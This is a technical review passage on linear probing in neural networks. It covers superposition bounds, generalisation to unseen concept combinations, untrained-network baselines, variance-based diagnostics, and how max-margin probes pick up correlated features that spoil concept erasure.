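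Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare the two theorems for a million concepts (m) with 100 active at once (k). They calculate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and note that a typical layer of 4,096 activations lies between the two. Both figures assume that the theorems' unspecified constants equal 1. In their simulations, non-linear recovery started to work at about twice k ln(m/k), which would raise the 920 to about 1,840.

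The figure of 20,000 is less certain. Garg and colleagues' lower bound on reading feature values holds only if ε is larger than √(5k³/m), which is 2.2 here. A probe that always returns zero is never wrong by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't apply at any useful level of error. The version for yes-or-no features has a looser stated condition, but its proof requires m to be larger than about 4k³, which is four million here. A layer with 4,096 activations may well be too small to read every combination linearly in this example, but the theorems don't prove it.

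### Reading typical combinations

Real texts don't contain every combination of 20 concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks how many dimensions linear probes need for one fixed set of active features. The feature directions are independent and uniformly random, the feature values lie between −1 and 1, and each feature's probe vector is again its representation vector.

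The interference on a probe is now a sum of k random terms, some positive and some negative, which largely cancel. The inner product of two random directions is typically about 1/√d. If all k terms had the same sign, they would add up to about k/√d, but with random signs the total is typically about √(k/d). A bound on the tail of this sum, combined with a union bound over the m probes, shows that every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

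d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

With k = 20, m = 100,000, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and no noise in the activations, about 2,700 dimensions are enough. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the formula allows 30 features to be active at once, while the worst-case construction allows only 4.

Vompa reserves part of the permitted error for noise in the activations, which leaves less for interference and increases the sufficient dimension. Reserving half of the permitted error quadruples that dimension to about 10,800.

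The table compares the guarantees for k = 20 and m = 100,000. The value for basis pursuit uses a constant of 2, taken from simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Order of the sufficient dimension | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | every 20-sparse input | k log(m/k) | about 340 |
| Linear probes | every 20-sparse input | k² log m | about 88,000 |
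| Linear probes | a fixed set of 20 features, with 99% probability | k log m | about 2,700 |

#### Two different questions

The two results for linear probes are compatible because a dictionary can work for nearly all combinations of features and still fail badly on some. With random directions in 2,700 dimensions, the total interference from 20 features has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an error of 0.5 is very unlikely. The interference is much larger when the 20 active features are the ones, out of 100,000, whose directions align best with a particular probe. Their inner products with the probe average about 0.07, so together they produce a reading of about 1.5 for a feature that is absent.

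There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 features from 100,000. A union bound can extend Vompa's inequality to all of these sets, with every choice of signs for the feature values. This raises the logarithm in the formula from 16.8 to about 219 and the sufficient dimension to about 35,000. The logarithm of the number of sets grows roughly like k log(m/k), and the formula multiplies it by k, which produces the k² in the worst-case result. The simpler construction's 88,000 dimensions are therefore more than the worst case needs.

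The 99% in Vompa's theorem is a probability over the random dictionary, the feature values and the noise. A trained network, however, has one fixed dictionary. If that dictionary were a random draw, and the combinations of features in the texts did not depend on it, the expected share of texts with a failed reading would be at most 1%, so at least 90% of such dictionaries would fail on at most 10% of texts.

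But a network learns its directions from the same texts that determine which features occur together. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that rarely occur together point in opposite directions, while correlated features can form clusters. A dictionary learned this way could do better than a random one on familiar combinations of features and worse on unusual ones. Vompa's example of an unusual combination is "Christmas in July", where the overlap between "Christmas" and "December" no longer helps.

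Vompa also measured failure rates in simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. A Gaussian approximation predicted the rates closely when failures were rare. The simulated dictionaries were random too, so the simulations test the inequality but not its relevance to trained networks. Vompa calls that relevance speculative.

#### Accurate classification with a low regression score

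Shi and colleagues also show that if m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear probes on d activations can explain at most d/m of a feature's variance on average. With 4,096 activations and 100,000 features, that is about 4%. Yet a layer of that width is wide enough for Vompa's guarantee that a threshold detects nearly every feature correctly.

The two results are compatible because each feature is rare. If all the features are equally common, each appears in 1 of every 5,000 texts, so it has very little variance to explain, while every text contains interference. A regression score would suggest that the layer hardly represents the feature, even though a linear classifier could detect it almost perfectly.

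### Sufficient dimensions and sufficient examples

None of these theorems determines how many labelled examples a researcher needs, because they assume that whoever builds the probes knows the feature directions.

The earlier formula for difference-in-means probes can be used to estimate roughly how many labels are needed to find a usable direction. Suppose the layer has 2,700 random dimensions, 20 features are active in each text, and the other features vary independently of the target feature. With one positive and one negative example, the probe's error is about 18%. With ten of each, it is about 0.5%, although the fitted direction still has a cosine of only about 0.45 with the true one, because the other features in the 20 examples do not fully average out of the class means.

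This is a favourable case. The labelled set is balanced, but finding ten positive examples of a feature that occurs in 1 of every 5,000 texts requires searching about 50,000 randomly chosen texts. If the positive examples also tend to share another feature, that feature's direction does not average out, and the probe learns to respond to the other feature too.

### Probes on unseen combinations

Even when the dictionary supports a good linear probe, a probe trained on some combinations of concepts may fail on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this with simulated data, leaving certain combinations out of training. Their simplest design has three concepts, with at most two active at once. The training set contains concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, and the test set pairs concepts 1 and 3.

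Suppose the three concepts lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and every active concept has the value 1. The activations for the three pairs form the corners of an equilateral triangle. A max-margin probe for concept 1, trained on the first two pairs, puts its boundary halfway between their corners. This line passes through the third corner, so the probe fits its training data perfectly but cannot classify the third pair. A different line would separate both pairs that contain concept 1 from the pair that doesn't, but nothing in the training set favours it.

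When concepts take a range of values, there may be no linear boundary that separates the classes correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues labelled examples by whether the value of concept 1 exceeded 0.5. This boundary is flat in the space of concept values, but when there are fewer activations than concepts, the boundary in activation space can be curved or may not exist.

In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes correctly classified 83% of examples with unseen combinations. A sparse-coding method that first estimated the dictionary from unlabelled data reached 92%, and one that knew the true dictionary reached about 97%, so the information was available in the activations. With several thousand concepts, however, the estimated directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the method that used them did worse than the linear probe.

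#### When a few combinations are enough

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove a more encouraging result for images labelled with two concepts, such as colour and shape, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They assume that an image's activation vector is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. Training on two combinations for each colour and each shape is then enough to generalise perfectly to all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. This works because, under the assumption, the vector for an unseen red square equals the vector for a red circle plus the vector for a blue square, minus the vector for a blue circle.

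Uselis and colleagues also trained image networks from scratch. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the training images covered a greater variety of combinations, but not when there were more images of the same combinations. Probes on features from the pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that these models' features are only partly additive.

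Even when activations are sums of concept vectors, a max-margin probe can change with the combinations it was trained on, as in the triangle example. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove what is required for probes to stay the same, for yes-or-no concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The probes must classify every combination correctly and predict the same probabilities whichever valid training set is used. A training set is valid if it covers just over half of all combinations, or if it consists of one combination plus those that differ from it in exactly one concept.

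Under these conditions, the activations must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes caused by switching on different concepts must be perpendicular to each other. The probe's training approaches the max-margin solution, whose weights point from one class towards the other. Stability means that changing another concept must not change this probe's score, so that concept's direction must be perpendicular to the weights. Conversely, activations with this structure always produce probes that generalise.

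If linear probes must read every combination of concepts correctly, with no limit on how many are active, the layer needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, so superposition is impossible. For example, three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough. In the results of Garg and colleagues and of Vompa, the number of features can exceed d only because the features are sparse.

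The 2026 paper also measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models match the required structure. A sum of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the activations that the probes use. Directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.1. Models with a more additive structure had more accurate probes on unseen combinations, but this correlation across models doesn't establish that the structure caused the better performance.

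#### Evidence from language models

There is less direct evidence for language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on Gemma-2-2B with eight text datasets, where linear probes averaged 95.6% accuracy and their sparse-coding method averaged 95.8%. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts from training. Whether the large failures in their simulations also occur on real text therefore remains untested.

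In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the model's own mistakes instead of a probe's. They used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model could answer both steps separately. They measured the overlap between the two steps as the cosine between their activations, after subtracting the average activations of similar prompts. The model failed more often on the combined question when the overlap was larger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions with similar overlap. Grouping averages out much of the variation between individual questions, so overlap predicts single mistakes less well than this figure suggests.

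Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between features in superposition. Their results fit that explanation, but they measured overlap between activation vectors, and Garg and colleagues' construction shows that representation vectors can overlap strongly without interfering. Testing the explanation directly would require knowing the directions along which the model's later layers read each concept.

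## Linear readout from random, untrained features

A linear probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. If a layer has random weights and enough neurons, a weighted sum of its outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Certain training objectives also make concepts linearly readable, but an accurate probe alone doesn't show that training did so. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt) therefore argues that probe accuracy is weak evidence about how a network organises its activations, and proposes three further measurements.

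### Random features and kernels

A kernel κ(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods predict a quantity for a new input from its similarity to every training input, which is slow for large datasets. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposes a faster method, which passes each input through randomly drawn functions and fits an ordinary linear model to the resulting features. The functions are chosen so that the inner product of two feature vectors approximates the kernel.

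One such random feature is √2·cos(w·x + b), where w is a standard Gaussian vector and b is a uniform random angle. For two inputs x and x′, the product of their features averages exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) over random draws of w and b. This average is 0.61 for inputs at distance 1 and 0.01 for inputs at distance 3. The neurons of an untrained layer are also random features, so a linear probe on a wide untrained layer behaves much like a kernel method.

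Each kernel has an associated space of functions, made up of weighted sums of similarities to fixed inputs and the limits of such sums. Every function in the space has a norm, which tends to be large for functions that change abruptly. Suppose that k concept variables lie in this space with norms of at most B, and that no random feature exceeds K in absolute value. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that if the layer has at least

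kK²B² / (εδ)

features, then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout recovers the variables with a total mean squared error of at most ε.

Any function in the kernel space is a weighted average over all possible random features, with weights whose mean square is at most B². The layer's d features are a random sample of these. Suppose a probe gives each sampled feature its weight from the full average, divided by d. Its expected output over the draws equals the function's value, and its variance is at most K²B²/d. Summing the k variances and applying Markov's inequality gives the stated width and completes the proof.

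For the cosine features, K² is 2. If a single concept has variance 1 and norm 5, the expected squared error with 4,096 features is at most 50/4,096, or about 0.012. The probe's forward R², the share of the concept's variance it explains, is therefore at least about 0.99 on average. With 10,000 features, the squared error is at most 0.1 with at least 95% probability.

The proposition shows only that a good readout exists, but it can be learned fairly efficiently from labelled data. The squared length of the readout's weights, on the same scale as the kernel, averages at most B² regardless of the layer's width, so we can use bounds that depend on the length of the weights instead of the dimension.

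The condition on the norm is restrictive, though. The space of the Gaussian kernel above does not even contain the coordinates of the input. Functions in the space can approximate them, but B grows as the approximation improves. Whether a city lies in a particular country is far from a smooth function of the letters in a sentence. For such a concept, B may be so large that the bound is useless, and high accuracy on new cities would be better evidence that the network had learned something.

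### Fitting any labels and separating whole classes

The proposition covers all inputs but only sufficiently smooth concepts. Other theorems cover every labelling of a fixed list of N inputs, by showing when the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent.

Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps*, study one random layer of threshold neurons, whose output depends only on the sign of their input. They prove that the activation vectors are independent with high probability once the width exceeds a threshold that depends on the input dimension and on θ, the smallest angle between inputs. In general dimension, that threshold grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Becchetti and colleagues reduced it to

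(8π/θ)·max(N, 4 ln(1/δ)),

which also covers ReLU neurons and does not depend on the input dimension. Their condition also excludes inputs that point in nearly opposite directions. For the earlier example of 1,200 inputs, this is about 302,000 neurons, twice the bound on the expected number, and the failure probability is then negligible.

The proof adds neurons one at a time. As long as the activation vectors are linearly dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero at every neuron so far. Each input defines a hyperplane in the space of a neuron's weights, and crossing it switches the neuron on or off for that input. Moving the weights across exactly one of these hyperplanes changes the neuron's behaviour on one input only, so the weighted sum can't be zero on both sides. A small random move crosses exactly one relevant hyperplane with probability at least θ/(2π). A new random neuron therefore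 breaks the dependence with at least half that probability, the θ/(4π) given earlier.

The non-linearity is essential. If each neuron squared its input, a layer with ten-dimensional inputs could produce at most 55 linearly independent activation vectors, however many neurons it had.

*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gives conditions under which two random layers make entire classes linearly separable, including unsampled inputs. Each class must be a finite union of convex regions, with a gap between every positive and every negative region. The directions from a negative region to a positive one must also not include two opposite directions, even in the limit. The first layer then makes each negative region linearly separable from the whole positive class, and the second combines these separations into one hyperplane. *The Separation Capacity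 of Random Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar first step, with individual negative points instead of regions.

The required widths grow at most linearly with the dimension of the classes, but the other factors are enormous. For example, suppose there are two positive regions and one negative region, no farther from the origin than three times the gap between them. Suppose also that the theorem's measure of how much a separating direction can turn is 0.5 out of 1. If the unspecified constants are all 1, the second layer needs about 10⁷⁶ neurons for 95% confidence.

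Liu and Yang also give an example in which random layers fail and trained ones can succeed. Three parallel strips extend infinitely to the right, with the negative class in the middle strip and the positive class in the other two. Far enough to the right, almost every random neuron is either always on or always off, so the network is linear there and cannot separate the middle strip from both of its neighbours. Random networks of any fixed depth and width therefore fail to separate the classes with probability 1, although two hidden layers with suitable weights can.

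### Control tasks and untrained baselines

Researchers knew before these theorems that a probe might learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this in probes that label each word in a sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

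On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was much lower. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

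The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, which makes the task quite unlike natural language.

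Later controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning lets a model recover the answer. Some positions in the chain succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The main probes outperform this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

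A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. It doesn't test whether the network had to learn anything, so a probe on a random layer can pass it. For example, if object position is a smooth function of the image, a probe on a wide random layer can predict position in new images but not labels assigned to those images at random. Checking whether the probe's success depends on training requires probing an untrained copy of the network.

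*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test by repeating the whole analysis on 100 copies of a network with fresh random weights. If k copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. Probes for film-review sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers.

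The other layers may still contain the information. Even the embeddings of individual words indicate their likely part of speech, and much of this information remains after random layers. One test used copies of Pythia-160M with random layers but the trained embeddings. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. Probing the trained layers worked only slightly better than probing the embeddings, so most of the information the probe read was already present before the first layer.

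### The three diagnostics

An untrained baseline measures how much accuracy training adds. Kutluozen and colleagues also ask how much of the representation the concepts occupy. They define a linear world model as a layer whose activations are nearly a linear function of the chosen concept variables:

h(x) = Wz(x) + μ + e(x).

Here z contains the concept variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1; μ is the average activation vector; and e is a remainder uncorrelated with z. The variance of e must be at most σ² times the variance of Wz, for a small σ². Requiring only that linear probes be accurate is a much weaker condition, because they can read z from directions that hardly contribute to the total variance.

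#### Reverse predictivity

The first diagnostic reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the concepts. Its score, the reverse R², is the share of the activations' total variance that the best linear prediction explains. Because e is uncorrelated with z, no linear function of z can predict any part of it, so the best prediction is Wz + μ and the error is e. For the same reason, the total variance is the sum of the two parts. Therefore

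reverse R² = var(Wz) / (var(Wz) + var(e)),

where var adds up the variances of all the activations. A linear world model with σ² = 0.05 scores at least 0.95.

Suppose a layer has 50 activations, each with variance 1. The first equals the concept, and the other 49 are uncorrelated with it. A probe that reads the first activation predicts the concept perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 1/50. The reverse R² would be the same if a single activation with variance 49 replaced the other 49.

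The remaining 98% of the variance may still depend on the concept. If the concept z is a standard Gaussian, z² is uncorrelated with z, so a layer with activations z and 4.95z² also has a reverse R² of 2%. All of the layer's variance comes from the concept, but its activations lie on a parabola instead of a line.

Kutluozen and colleagues compare the score with the most that r variables can explain, which is the variance along the r leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. In the layer with 50 equal variances, this maximum is 2% for one concept, and the concept reaches it. If the only other activation has variance 49, the concept still explains 2%, but the maximum is 98%, so it reaches only about a fiftieth of it. So a low raw score can mean either that something else dominates the layer or that the layer has many equally strong directions.

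#### Spectral concentration and transfer

The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, tests whether the r leading principal components are linear functions of the concepts. It rescales each component to variance 1 and computes the reverse R² on them. For the parabola the result is zero, because the leading component contains only z².

The third diagnostic is to train a probe under one condition and test it under another, such as on pictures of the same scenes in a different style. In a linear world model, the direction the probe learned should carry over, but a probe on a rich set of non-linear features may depend on details of the first condition.

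### Random and trained networks in simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on points drawn uniformly from a square, with the two coordinates as the concepts. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small ReLU network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights.

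The table gives the results at a width of 1,024, but the forward R² of the random networks was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. In the transfer test, probes trained on points near the centre of the square predicted the coordinates of points farther out.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
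| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reading a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the coordinates into the directions with the most variance.

At this width, only the raw reverse R² clearly distinguishes the random network from the trained ones. The random network's spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 here, and its transfer score also approached that of the trained networks. Comparison with the ceiling doesn't clearly distinguish it either, because the coordinates reach about four fifths of the ceiling in the random network.

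The reverse R² of random networks levels off near 0.2 as they widen. Kutluozen and colleagues expected it to fall towards zero and attribute the plateau to finite width. But widening a random layer should produce a plateau, because each new neuron adds variance that is linear in the coordinates and variance that isn't, in roughly the same proportion as the neurons before it. The fixed cosines already have a reverse R² of 0.245 before the network processes them.

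### Six pretrained vision transformers

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and rendered each in two styles. They probed for the concepts, which are the 12 position coordinates, in the last layer of six image networks and of untrained copies with the same architecture. The table lists the trained network's score first, then the untrained copy's. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

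| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
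| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training increased the reverse R² far more than the forward R², but no network came close to a linear world model. The three DINOv3 networks have 384, 768 and 1,024 activations in this layer, and linear probes decode position better from the wider untrained copies. The random-features proposition predicts this trend, although the networks also differ in other ways.

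The untrained baseline depends on the probe's ridge penalty. The untrained DINOv3-B reached a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when the penalty was tuned. Untrained activations have much less variance than trained ones, so the same penalty shrinks their contribution more. A researcher who doesn't tune the penalty separately for the untrained model will overstate what training added.

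As a control, a linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, had a forward R² of 0.995, and the positions reached 0.42 of their ceiling. Both figures are higher than for any network in the table. This makes the networks' results harder to interpret, because the positions were linearly readable before any network processed the images, and a high share of the ceiling does not require learning.

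On images of single objects against plain backgrounds, untrained networks sometimes scored higher than trained ones. For DINOv3-B on the 3D Shapes dataset, the forward R² was 0.96 with or without training, while the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. Position, size and colour account for most of the differences between such images, so a network that barely changes its input does well. But the trained network scored slightly higher when cyclic factors were coded as single numbers, like the other factors, instead of as sines and cosines.

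Results were clearer for photographs of faces, where Kutluozen and colleagues used 40 yes-or-no attributes of 20,000 CelebA images as concepts. The attributes reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceiling in trained DINOv3-B and CLIP networks, and 0.07 to 0.11 in untrained ones.

### Low variance and use

Kutluozen and colleagues describe their diagnostics as necessary conditions, so low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but high scores do not establish one. Low scores also do not show that the network ignores a concept. For example, the hallucination direction discussed earlier accounted for less than 3% of the variance but still affected a model's answers.

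*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a simple network that learned to output two features, one easy and one hard, which were equally important by design. It output both perfectly on new inputs. In the original experiments (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024), the easy feature is the value of a single input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four inputs is odd. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%.

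The output layer is a linear classifier on both features, so it can compensate for a low-variance direction with a larger weight. A tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in standard deviation, so a weight about three times as large is enough. A concept can therefore have a reverse R² of 5% even when half of the network's task depends on it.

Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn simple features first and continue to represent them more strongly. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Some of it remained, partly because a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

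## Separable concepts and probes that use correlated features

The coordinates that encode a concept in a layer may be enough to classify every training example correctly. A probe then gains no training accuracy from the layer's other coordinates. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a max-margin probe can still use those other coordinates, because doing so widens its margin. The probe then depends partly on features that are only correlated with the concept in the training data.

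### The lemma and its proof

The setting favours the probe by assuming that the activations split into two groups of coordinates: z_p, which changes when the concept changes, and z_m, which holds the features for the network's main task. For example, a network that predicts professions from biographies might keep gender in z_p and profession in z_m. The labels are +1 or −1, and the probe's boundary passes through the origin.

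The lemma makes two further assumptions:

- Some linear function of z_p alone classifies every training example correctly. The "clean" probe is the one with the widest margin among those that use only z_p.
- Some linear function of z_m alone correctly classifies the training examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe on all the coordinates gives z_m non-zero weight. The second assumption covers only the nearest examples, which may be a handful out of thousands, so z_m may predict the concept poorly in the rest of the data.

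The proof shows that tilting the clean probe slightly increases its margin. Scale the clean probe's weights so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 in the correct direction, and let W be the length of the weight vector. The margin is then 1/W. Multiply the weights on z_p by cos θ and add weights of length W·sin θ on z_m, in the direction that classifies the nearest examples correctly. The weight vector still has length W, so the margin has grown if every example now scores above 1.

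One of the nearest examples now scores

cos θ + Wβ·sin θ,

where β is a positive number that measures how far z_m puts the example on the correct side. For a small angle, the first term falls by about θ²/2, while the second adds about Wβθ. The gain is larger if θ is small enough. All other examples scored above 1 before the tilt, and a small enough tilt leaves them there. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one, which was the best probe that ignores z_m.

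Kumar and colleagues show that the second assumption is also necessary if z_p is a single coordinate. A probe that uses z_m and has at least the clean probe's margin must put less weight on the concept coordinate. Each of the nearest examples then loses part of its score, and z_m must make up the loss on every one. With several concept coordinates, the probe may use z_m even if one of the nearest examples contradicts the correlation.

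### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the concept coordinate equals the label y and the other coordinate equals 0.5y. All positives lie at (1, 0.5) and all negatives at (−1, −0.5). The clean probe has weights (1, 0) and a margin of 1. The max-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two points, so its weights are proportional to (1, 0.5). Its margin is √1.25, or about 1.12.

Suppose the second coordinate becomes −3y in deployment, while the concept coordinate stays the same. A positive example then lies at (1, −3) and scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This probe misclassifies every example, although the clean probe would still classify them all correctly.

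More data from the training distribution would not have helped. Each new example falls on one of the same two points, so adding examples doesn't change the probe. Its held-out error is zero, and the shift term accounts for the whole loss in the earlier sum of approximation, estimation and shift. A larger sample helps only if the distribution contains exceptions to the correlation. In this example, a single positive at (1, −0.5) would return the max-margin weights to (1, 0).

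Logistic regression without a penalty has the same problem because its direction approaches the max-margin one as training on separable data continues. In practice, training may end far from this limit, and the solution also depends on the optimiser. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports that Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, reached significantly different solutions.

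The probe also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Standardising the activations stretches the second coordinate from 0.5y to y, so the probe relies equally on both. It then predicts wrongly once the second coordinate passes −0.5y, instead of −2y without standardising.

### Other fitting methods

The lemma covers only max-margin probes. In the example, other methods also use the second coordinate when the correlation is perfect, but they respond differently to exceptions. The table gives the weight on the second coordinate per unit of weight on the concept coordinate. In the last column, the second coordinate is −0.5y for 10% of the examples in each class.

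| Fitting method | No exceptions | 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Least squares (shortest solution) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, adding 0.1 to each eigenvalue | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A ridge penalty makes the probe use the correlated feature again, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. A few exceptions barely change the difference-in-means probe because they hardly move the class averages. If the second coordinate became −3y, the difference-in-means probe would still get every prediction wrong, while the ridge probe would get every one right.

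The difference in means can also be the safer choice. Suppose half the examples are exceptions at (3, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5), far from the boundary. The max-margin probe's weights stay at (1, 0.5) because they depend only on the examples nearest the boundary. The second coordinate now averages zero in both classes, so the difference-in-means probe gives it zero weight.

The lemma doesn't apply when the classes overlap, because no probe separates them. In that case, a logistic probe will use a correlated feature if it improves the predicted probabilities. If the feature adds no information beyond the concept coordinates, and the logistic model is correct, the feature's weight shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

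### Erasing a concept by projection

Some researchers use a probe's direction to erase a concept from the activations, for example to stop a classifier from using gender. Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, fits a linear probe, projects every activation vector onto the subspace perpendicular to the probe's weights, and repeats. Amnesic probing applies the same procedure to test whether a network uses a concept. If the network's accuracy on its main task falls after the erasure, the researcher concludes that the network was using the concept.

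Both uses go wrong if the probe's direction is tilted. Projecting out (1, 0.5) replaces the second coordinate with

0.8·z_m − 0.4·z_p.

Suppose the first coordinate, z_p, represents gender, the second, z_m, represents profession, and the network's profession classifier uses only the second. Before the projection, two people with z_m = 0.4 get the same prediction even if one has z_p = 1 and the other has z_p = −1. After the projection, their second coordinates are −0.08 and 0.72, so the classifier now gives them opposite predictions because of their gender.

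Kumar and colleagues prove that this mixing occurs whenever the probe uses both groups of coordinates. Later projections cannot undo it, because each projection only removes a direction and never restores one. If each new probe finds a new direction, repeated projection can destroy everything in the representation.

#### The 2022 experiments

They tested this on classifiers trained not to use the concept, so correct erasure should have changed nothing. On Multi-NLI, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". On two Twitter datasets, the concepts were the author's gender and race. On a synthetic dataset, the classifier detected number words, and the concept was sentence length.

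After repeated projection, accuracy on Multi-NLI fell to chance at every level of correlation between task and concept except zero. On the Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. Stopping when accuracy first dropped could also do harm. On the synthetic data, when the task and concept labels agreed for 80% of examples, changing the sentence length at that point shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the original classifiers used the concepts.

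Only the synthetic data were close to the lemma's favourable setting. On Multi-NLI, the probe's accuracy was about 50% when task and concept were uncorrelated, so the concept was not linearly readable from the layer. The probe used task features because nothing else could raise its accuracy, which is a more familiar problem than the one in the lemma.

#### Later erasure methods

Erasure does not require a fitted probe; LEACE, for example, uses the equal-means theorem instead. But any method that makes a concept linearly unreadable must also remove whatever else predicts it. When 10% of examples are exceptions, the second coordinate alone predicts the concept 90% of the time, so no method can fully preserve that coordinate and still hide the concept.

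*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) looks for ways to keep task information while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can recover the concept. According to the paper, several earlier attempts to keep more task information gave up this guarantee. The two goals may conflict less when the task has many other useful features. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that, after gender was erased from representations of biographies, three kinds of non-linear probe predicted it with accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers on the same representations still predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy.

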